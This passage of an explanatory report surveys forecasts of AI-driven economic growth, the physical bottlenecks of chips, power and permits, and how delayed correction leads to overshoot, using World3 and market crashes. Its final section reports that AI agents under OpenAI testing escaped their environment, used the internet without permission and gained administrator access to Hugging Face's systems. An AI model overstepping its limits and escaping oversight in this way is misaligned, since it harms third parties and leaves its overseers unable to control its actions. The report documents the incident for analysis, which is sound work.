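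GATE, a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, also produces very fast growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50–70% of tasks. They then added three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

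The default version of GATE is hard to take literally. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, while the IMF expects 3.4%, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They see this as some evidence that actual investment is too low, but grant that investors may know of obstacles the model omits. Such obstacles seem at least as likely an explanation, given how unlikely the growth forecast is. GATE leaves out robotics and the time firms need to adopt new technology, but it also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, including general technological progress.

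*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers. In Agent World, it can replace any worker or researcher, and each AI agent does the work of one to ten people. Across 1,000 simulations with different inputs, average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World.

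In the simulations, Agent World's output by 2045 is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of that gap. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, the ratio would be only about 1.65. The simulations also favour Agent World by assuming that AI is safe and that the transition has no costs.

| Projection | Work that AI takes over | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of output over ten years | 0.07% a year *added* |
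| RAND, Tool World | None without people | 2.0% a year |
| RAND, Agent World | Any task, if computing power allows | 5.8% a year (median 4.6%) |
| GATE with frictions | 40% of tasks | 12% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, fastest scenario | Progressively harder tasks | 18% a year |
| GATE, default | 30% of tasks | Over 20% a year |

Two assumptions account for most of the spread. One is the share of tasks that AI can take over within the period. Suppose Acemoglu's 5% of output corresponds to 5% of tasks, and AI makes all of them instantaneous. Even if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, the formula above gives a total gain of only 5% with rigid tasks and 14% with GATE's ρ of −0.65. Over ten years, either gain is far below explosive growth, which would require AI to do tasks that Acemoglu expects it to keep failing at.

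The other is how quickly AI workers can multiply. Sytsma's model lets AI do everything, yet growth in the typical run stays below 5% a year. The two inputs that best explained the differences between runs were the number of AI workers a given amount of computing power can support, which varied a thousandfold, and the share of output that goes into computing. Automated research makes the fastest runs much faster. Agent World's growth advantage exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045 when AI agents made up over 90% of researchers, but it was small when they made up 10–50%.

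Slow adoption explains less of the gap. Shenk contrasts Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5% a year to productivity growth, with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose models give barely 0.5%. Both think AI is useful but disagree about how soon regulated industries such as health care will adopt it. That disagreement makes only a threefold difference, and the frictions in GATE likewise slow growth without returning it to normal.

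### Why economists still disagree

Davidson bases his case partly on history. The world's annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He attributes much of this acceleration to the population loop that Kremer described, and he expects AI workers to restart it. He argues that even readers who distrust that explanation shouldn't rule out another rise in the growth rate, because it has risen so many times before.

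Davidson also considered evidence against explosive growth. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, though the survey had not prompted them to consider advanced AI. Davidson accepted that explosive growth was unlikely within about 20 years of his 2021 report, because no part of the economy showed unusual growth. He put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI robots could replace all human workers. Without such AI, he thought stagnation quite plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers while ideas kept getting harder to find.

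Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict AI, but the restrictions would probably have to cover most of the world and last for decades. Britain banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans.

Automation could also be slow, with robotics lagging far behind office work. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years at a steady pace. Erdil and Besiroglu think 80 years is implausibly long and that the slowest likely transition would take 30 to 40 years.

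Unreliable AI is a more serious obstacle in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If people still have to do 25% of tasks because AI needs supervision or humans must make the decisions, and ρ is −2, output rises only eightfold. Growth would be explosive only if that increase happened within about eight years. They consider both values pessimistic but don't rule them out.

Several weak objections can add up to a strong one. For example, if six independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them would prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the obstacles aren't independent, since many of them matter only if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

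In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about what past automation shows. Clancy describes an economy that automates 1% of research tasks each year and retrains the displaced workers, so each remaining task gets about 1% more labour. If each task also becomes 1% harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. This fits the twentieth century, when machines took over a great deal of work without speeding up growth. For growth to speed up, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than before, or automate all of them.

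Besiroglu expects faster AI progress to speed up economic growth because AI could take over many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines replaced small parts of production and needed engineers to redesign the rest. Investors can also buy more computing power much faster than societies can train more engineers. Clancy answers that AI computing had already grown enormously over the previous decade without raising economic growth.

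Clancy also lists what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, many professions require licences, and audiences pay to see human performers. In contests such as advertising for rival products, better AI on both sides may cancel out. And when AI makes a service very cheap, people may spend little more on it, so the sectors where AI works best shrink as a share of the economy and growth depends more on the slow ones. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

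Besiroglu thinks researchers could avoid much of the waiting by testing tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, or by replacing some experiments with simulations. These methods would help researchers choose among many designs, but would do little for a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu at 65%. They define this as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, so a brief surge from partial automation wouldn't count. More fundamentally, Clancy objects that economists built their models to explain growth of a few percent a year, and simplifications that were harmless at those rates may not be at 30%. This is a good reason to distrust any precise growth forecast, but it gives less support to a probability as low as 10%, because a model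 that fails outside its range could be wrong in either direction.

### Data that comes from doing the work

In most of these models, the forecaster decides how fast automation proceeds. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on data. AI needs examples of a task to learn it, and people and machines produce those examples whenever they do the task. More data makes machines more productive at that task, and firms switch from workers to machines once machines do it more cheaply.

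If the stock of machines is fixed, automation is slow. When tasks complement each other strongly enough, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, but the share left to people falls more and more slowly, with a long tail of tasks that are still cheaper to give to workers. When tasks can easily substitute for each other, machines can concentrate on those that already have the most data, and automation may stay partial unless data from one task helps with others.

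If the economy can keep adding machines, however, output reaches infinity in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. In the earlier equation for machines that build machines, the growth rate is s × A − w. Here, more output also generates more data, which raises A. If A rises in proportion to Y^ω, for any ω (omega) above zero, growth keeps accelerating. In the terms used for population, the growth exponent p is 1 + ω, which is above 1.

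This result weakens the bottleneck argument, because the tasks that hold back the economy also generate the data that eventually automates them. It depends, however, on several conditions:

- Machines can learn every task from enough data, and their productivity has no upper limit.
- Data never loses its value.
- Investors can keep adding machines, and no fixed input such as land gets in the way.

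"Finite time" can also be very long. With ω at 0.1, initial output growth of 3% a year and 5% of machines wearing out annually, output takes about two centuries to become infinite. The mathematics shows that the loop can explode, but predicting when requires a measured value of ω.

The early stages may also be uneven across sectors. Farboodi and colleagues consider a core of data-rich work, such as software, whose data is of little use elsewhere. As machines become more productive in the core, firms have more reason to put new machines there, so a stronger feedback loop in software can delay automation in the rest of the economy. AI research could therefore progress very fast for some time while output grows at an ordinary rate.

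### What the output figures can show so far

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has not shown up in world output, which is still growing at about 3% a year. In May 2026, Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. US Census data showed that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had used AI, wage gaps between occupations were not narrowing, and scientific productivity had not started to rise.

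These figures count against the most aggressive simulations, such as GATE's default run, but we can't use them to choose between the other forecasts. Acemoglu expects an effect of 0.07% a year, which would be too small to see in data that moves by several tenths of a point for other reasons. Most forecasts of explosive growth concern a later period, when AI does most tasks, so they are also compatible with ordinary growth in 2026.

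Even fairly substantial automation would be hard to see in GDP. If AI had made 2% of tasks instantaneous over the past three years, and the displaced workers had moved to other work, output would be about 2–4% higher in total. That is roughly one percentage point of growth a year, which a rise in oil prices or a trade dispute could hide. GDP can also overstate AI's effect on productivity, because statisticians count the construction of data centres as output, so an AI building boom raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. Output per hour worked is a better guide, but it also rises when firms close their least efficient operations.

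Some gains may not appear in the statistics because people get the service free. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised measured US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. An omission of that size could hide nearly half of the effect Acemoglu projects, but not explosive growth.

More specific data could distinguish between the theories sooner than GDP. Shenk suggests watching whether AI spreads in heavily regulated work such as health care, and whether hard-to-automate occupations lose their pay advantage. For the ideas loop, the key sign would be research output starting to grow with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

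## How quickly chips, power and factories can follow

A company that wants more AI workers has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity, and some of those waits last years. Most growth models leave out these delays and assume an economy can add AI workers as fast as it can pay for them. AI could greatly shorten some of the waits but hardly change others.

### Cycle times from seconds to years

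Data crosses the globe in roughly a tenth of a second. A language model takes orders of magnitude longer to process a request, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so its responses take seconds to minutes. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's training at 90 to 100 days and calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. A single run of that size would take about 31 hours if it used the whole site. Frontier training runs still take three months or more, because developers have used the extra computing power to train larger models.

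For construction, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives 2025 estimates of how long AI companies wait for each kind of hardware. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average US wait for electricity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) discusses medical trials. The last column of the table lists what would still take time if AI did all the planning and design.

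| Step | Time | Source | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response | Seconds to minutes | Epoch AI | Computation |
| Software experiment the size of GPT-4's training | About 31 hours | Lee | Computation |
| Frontier training run | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues | Computation |
| Data centre | 1–2 years, up to 3 for the largest | Epoch AI | Deliveries and building work |
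| Large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI | Deliveries, building work, permits |
| Power for a new data centre | 4 years on average | Lovely | Grid studies, permits, new lines |
| New chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI | Specialised machines, permits, fine-tuning |
| Drug trial | 9 months at best, often years | Amodei | The body's response, safety rules |

Some construction times can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is shorter than the average wait for power, probably because the biggest developers choose places with spare electricity or generate their own.

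Legal requirements cause some of the longest waits. Federal environmental reviews in the US took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. PJM, the largest US grid operator, spends two years studying a new power plant or large data centre before connecting it. In November 2026 it proposed cutting this to 12 months (*Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*, The Business Times). Better software could speed up the calculations, but PJM needs regulators' permission to change the procedure. It has asked them to rule within 120 days.

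AI has less room to speed up biology, because cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments can take months, and some studies have to follow people for decades. Still, Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. In a standard trial, testing a drug with twice the effect takes only about a quarter as many patients. AI could therefore shorten trials by designing more effective drugs, even if it didn't change how trials are run.

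### Power, chips and the largest sites in late 2026

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

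Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Together, these trends imply that a site's computing per watt doubles about every 23 months. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The power record would then have barely more than doubled in a year and a half, slower than the recent trend, though a company could still start and finish a larger site before then.

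Electricity is scarce partly because both data centres and power plants must wait for permission to connect to the grid. By August 2026, US developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts (GW) for data centres, equal to 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. But TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that the analysts Wood Mackenzie expect utilities to commit to only about 28% of the requested power. At the end of 2025, about 8,200 projects with 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were waiting for permission to supply power, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2026).

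Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that the typical power project finished in 2008 took 22 months from connection request to operation, and that this had risen to 55 months by 2024. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for projects that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. But planned supply in PJM's region is still about 6.8 GW short of what the grid needs for reliability, roughly the demand of five or six sites the size of New Carlisle.

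In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects developers to complete 121 GW of US data centres in 2027–2030, out of 300 GW announced. That is about a hundred times the capacity of New Carlisle. Politics explains little of the shortfall. The governor-elect of Texas has promised a new pause on permits, which would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027. Slow construction already pushes nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment as well as local opposition.

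A chip manufacturer can expand an existing factory in about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, and Colossus 2 alone was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI expects that if a single company's computing investment reached about $300 billion, existing factories would no longer be enough and adding capacity would take four or five years.

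Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing hardware adds about a year to the wait for new hardware. OpenAI's hardware was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to around 2035. The later date depends on investors waiting to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. So far they have been less patient. Amazon, for instance, has been expanding three sites for Anthropic at the same time, and the largest sites showed no slowdown up to mid-2026. The predicted slowdown could still come later, since the longest waits begin only when companies need new chip factories.

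### Robots that build robots

These waits apply when people do the building. In an "industrial explosion", AI-directed robots would build more robots, factories and power plants, and the larger stock of machines would then build still more. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has discussed the idea with the physicist Damon Binder, whose estimates are the most detailed. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports his main result, that physical output would double roughly every year.

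Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes an AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. Remote work includes real-time control and spatial reasoning, so he argues that the same AI could operate robots. The robots would be cheap because they use much the same parts as cars. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and saves $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

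To find the maximum growth rate, Binder uses input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. A toy economy with two products shows the method. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.3 robots, making a robot takes 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.2 robots, and everything wears out within a year. An economy with 100 tonnes of steel and 100 robots can make 200 of each, so output doubles every year. Binder did the equivalent calculation for 402 US industries, using 2017 tables. Even with construction delays included, output doubled in well under two years.

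Binder calculates that if robots could staff new factories, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories would lack workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The build-up would start slowly, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, total production would take several years to double even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

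He answers several objections. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold once workers from the other 19 moved to it. Mining is about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, with doubling times closer to two years. Regulation would slow the build-up in some places, but the profits would tempt other countries to allow it.

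The estimate is more convincing about materials than about time. Input-output tables have a good record. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That tested how well the tables predict the amount of each input an economy needs. But an industrial explosion also depends on how quickly new plants start producing, and the tables leave out the time that permits and grid studies take.

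A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose machines would double output every year if they worked as soon as anyone ordered them. If each new plant instead takes τ years to start producing, the growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.69 × e^(−gτ)

because today's new plants come from investment that a smaller economy made τ years ago. With a delay of one year, output doubles every 19 months, close to Binder's result. With 4.8 years, the current median for US power projects, it doubles only every three years. That is about 26% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. It would be too pessimistic to apply the power queue to every factory, but the example shows that permits alone could decide whether growth counts as explosive.

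### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei reaches a more moderate conclusion by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. Extra intelligence adds little once something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force with too few planes. He lists five things that can limit the return: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so smarter physicists would mostly help by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

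He expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He thinks many important discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could have come years earlier, and that researchers could work on many of them at once. But he is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't start until others finish. If a treatment needs four rounds of trials and each takes a year, developing it takes at least four years, however many laboratories work on it.

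Binder's robots could remove shortages of equipment, including laboratories and accelerators, but they would do little to speed up the four rounds of trials. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around many limits over time, for example by replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells. His tenfold figure is a guess, and it depends on how many sequential steps research needs, which nobody has measured across a whole field.

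### What outsiders can see coming

Physical expansion is hard to hide. Epoch AI uses permits or satellite images of cleared land to date the start of a data centre's construction. By default, it assumes the centre will begin operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Epoch's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. According to Rystad Energy, about half of the US capacity planned for 2027–28 is already under construction or has a roof, so forecasters can count much of it now.

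Earlier signs are far less reliable. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project and wait to see which is quickest, and some never intend to build. When the utility Exelon began to require financial commitments, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. The head of the power company Vistra also blames speculation for inflated queues (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). On the supply side, the American Public Power Association reports that by the end of 2025 developers had completed just 13% of the power capacity requested in 2000–2020 and had withdrawn 75%.

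Forecast dates can move earlier, even for large sites. In 2025, Epoch AI's article on lead times gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data center. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected it in 2028.

Software progress gives outsiders much less warning, because a company needs no permit or delivery to start using a better model. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over a substantial part of AI research before anyone outside the companies notices. Satellite images don't help much, because a data centre looks the same whether its chips serve customers, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers.

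Forecasts of AI capability and economic output can therefore differ by years even when the forecasters agree about what will happen. Suppose AI that can do any remote job arrives at the start of 2029 and Binder's model of the build-up is right. Electricity generation would then grow by an average of 19% a year until 2033, and by 41% a year from then until 2035. If the rest of the economy followed the same path, growth would pass 30% a year only around 2033, about four years after the AI arrived. A power queue like today's would widen that gap.

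### Whether physical limits rule out a sudden change

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show how limits on power, cooling, memory and bandwidth could rule out a singularity. They work out the fastest possible rate of improvement at each level of capability, then add up the time needed to pass through every level. If the total is infinite, capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date.

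This is a sound argument against infinite growth, but it still allows a lasting tenfold speed-up in AI progress. To rule out a sudden change, someone would have to show that the ceiling is close to where we are now.

Physics allows far more computation per watt than today's chips deliver. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Colossus 2 uses roughly 900 watts for computing equivalent to one H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses about 300 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Even if an operation has to erase 10,000 bits, the same power could in principle support 30,000 times as much computation. Engineers may never get close to that, but the current limits come from today's chips, and factories still need time to produce better designs.

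Developers can also get more from the chips they already have. If the computing power needed to run an AI researcher halved every 4.5 months, in line with recent gains in training efficiency, a fixed set of chips could support 100 times as many AI researchers after about 30 months. In the accelerating model with returns to research effort of 1.39, it would take about 16 months. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Developers can also give training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could let them keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total computing power grew more slowly. This works only temporarily, and it leaves fewer chips for experiments or paying customers.

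Finance, software and other digital work need no new factories either. A bank could replace its forecasting models or analysts as soon as it trusted the new system, and a distant data centre could do the work with almost no added delay. Cybersecurity could change just as fast. The effect on total output would be smaller, because tasks that still need people or machines would limit it. But jobs, share prices and the security of computer networks could change within months, while the power plants for the next data centres still had no grid connection.

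## What happens when correction is slower than growth

If AI can change office work or computer security within months, the people who have to correct problems may fall far behind. Legislatures, courts and safety bodies often need years to respond. The response delay is the time between a change in a system and the effect of a correction to it. While the correction is on its way, a quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of

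2^(τ/d)

where τ (tau) is the response delay. The length of task that AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a response that takes two years meets a quantity 64 times as large as the one that prompted it. Suppose lawmakers start drafting a rule when AI systems can handle 12-hour tasks. By the time the rule takes effect, the systems can handle 768-hour tasks, which would take a person more than four months of full-time work. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the factor would be about 11.

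Some rules still work after this kind of growth. A requirement to report accidents works about as well for a strong system as for a weak one, but a safety test designed for 12-hour tasks may be useless for tasks that take months.

### The delayed logistic equation

Ecologists use a simple equation to study what happens when a limit on growth takes effect late:

dN/dt = g × N(t) × [1 − N(t−τ)/M]

N is the size of a population or any other growing quantity, M is the highest level it can sustain, and g is its growth rate while it is small. The term in square brackets slows growth as N rises. Without a delay, N follows an S-shaped curve. With a delay, the slowdown depends on how large N was some time ago. When N reaches M, the slowdown is still based on a smaller N, so growth continues for one more full delay. The fall afterwards goes on too long for the same reason.

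Whether N overshoots depends only on the product g × τ. Close to M, the gap between N and M, called x here, follows dx/dt = −g × x(t−τ). For the gap to close smoothly, it must shrink at some steady rate s, which requires

sτ × e^(−sτ) = gτ

The left side is at most 1/e, about 0.37. If gτ is above that, N cannot approach M smoothly and overshoots it. If gτ is above π/2, about 1.57, the correction arrives more than a quarter of a cycle late and the swings around M never die away.

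With a doubling time of four months, g is 0.173 a month. N therefore starts to overshoot when the delay reaches about two months, and keeps swinging indefinitely once it reaches about nine months. The table shows N over time, starting from a tiny size.

| Response delay | Highest point (sustainable level = 1) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | N settles at the sustainable level |
| 6 months | 1.3 | Swings that die away |
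| 9 months | 2.0 | Swings that die away very slowly |
| 12 months | 3.2 | Lasting swings, with lows of about 0.04 |
| 24 months | 24 | A fall almost to zero |

With a two-year delay, the peak is 24 rather than 64, because the signal gradually strengthens over the two years after N passes the sustainable level.

These figures illustrate the effect of delay and are not a forecast for AI. Nobody has shown that AI capability has a sustainable level of this kind, and capability would be unlikely to fall even if it did, since developers keep their software. The equation suits investment or population better, because both can shrink. It also assumes that people respond only to old measurements, but a government with a reliable forecast could act early, which would shorten the effective delay.

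### Overshoot in the World3 model

The best-known forecast of collapse caused by delayed correction is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors wrote for the Club of Rome, an international discussion group. Their computer model, World3, links population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution.

In the model's standard run, which assumes no major change in policy, industry reinvests part of its output and grows exponentially. As the best deposits run out, extracting resources takes up more of industry's capital and leaves less output to reinvest. Eventually new investment no longer replaces worn-out equipment, and industrial output falls. Food production falls too, because farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machines. The population is young and keeps having children, so it grows for some years before it also falls. Pollution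 adds another delay because it takes years to do its full harm, so by the time people notice the damage, they have already released the pollution that will cause the next several years of it.

The website Resilience puts the start of the decline in industrial output in the mid-2020s and in population in the mid-2030s. Several researchers have compared the model with real data. Graham Turner found that a scenario ending in collapse fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that growth stops within about a decade in the two best-fitting scenarios. Both scenarios then show declines, but only the one with heavy pollution ends in collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though the differences in fit were rarely large and sometimes insignificant. The scenarios had not yet diverged much, so a good fit to past data was weak evidence of which one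 the world was following.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's constants to match newer data. Their version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The lifetime of industrial equipment, the delay before pollution does harm and the time needed to develop land changed most relative to their old values. Researchers seem to know the model's delays poorly, even though the height and date of a peak depend on them.

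The recalibrated dates may already be wrong. The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* notes that the new version implied a significant slump by 2025, but motor vehicle production did not follow the model's curve. Vehicles are only one industry, but the IMF's estimate of 3.5% growth in world output for 2025 shows no slump either. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s, about half a century later than in the standard run.

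Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, note that World3's key assumptions about non-renewable resources and lasting pollution are hard to test with available data. Economists have long objected that the model has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price usually rises well before the mines are empty, and buyers start looking for substitutes. Prices therefore shorten the response delay for traded resources, but they do much less for pollution, which often costs the polluter nothing. World3 is a good demonstration of how delay can turn growth into collapse, but its record gives little reason to trust the dates it predicts.

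### Machines that act before people can react

The delays in World3 last years or decades. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that much shorter delays can also make people lose control of a machine. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car. Even a full understanding of what a fast machine does can't help people intervene if it comes after the machine has acted. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt in time needs to be certain they have given it the right goal.

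Stock markets provide some of the best-documented examples. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company had started a program to sell E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash (2010)* describes the resulting loop, in which the first sales raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

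By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic system at the CME exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover, even though no one had stopped the program, which kept selling until 2:51.

The two US market regulators' slides from a meeting later that month (SEC and CFTC, 2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Their staff report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), explains that a pause can help by giving traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. The timing suggests that the five-second pause was enough to break the loop, but buyers might have come back anyway, and one case isn't enough to tell.

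But the pause covered only one product. At about 2:45, buyers and sellers also became scarce in individual shares, some of which traded at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. In June the regulators approved a broader pause rule. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that exchanges would have to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke during a crash.

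Many price jumps are over before a person can react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and a person usually needs about a second to notice such a signal and act on it.

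The jumps that lasted over a second followed the statistical pattern seen in slower price movements, but the shorter ones did not. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below about a second, markets enter a phase in which only machines set prices. They argue that very fast programs have to be simple and that few simple strategies exist, so many programs make the same move at once. A revised version of the paper, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), argues that speed creates a new kind of behaviour once people can no longer intervene.

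Speed may not cause the jumps, though. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 such jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase doesn't show a steady trend, because 492 of the 2021 jumps happened on a single day in January. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before a jump, and the largest moves often involved little trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think most jumps happen when few orders are waiting in the market. Human traders can also cause this shortage by cancelling their orders. If this is right, slower programs would not necessarily prevent the jumps, but people still couldn't correct one while it was happening.

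People can also make things worse when they try to correct a fast machine in a hurry. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight servers, but staff missed one. When Knight started trading with the software on 1 August, orders meant for it activated old code on the eighth server, which flooded the market with unwanted trades. Automatic emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. According to the SEC's later order, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which then began running the old code too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A switch that stopped all trading would have halted the unwanted trades without anyone having to find the cause.

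### The Hugging Face attack by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and two news reports, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

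| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but the run continues |
| 4 July | An internal service that the agents have been misusing fails |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
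| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. About eight days later, OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Before that, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini reports.

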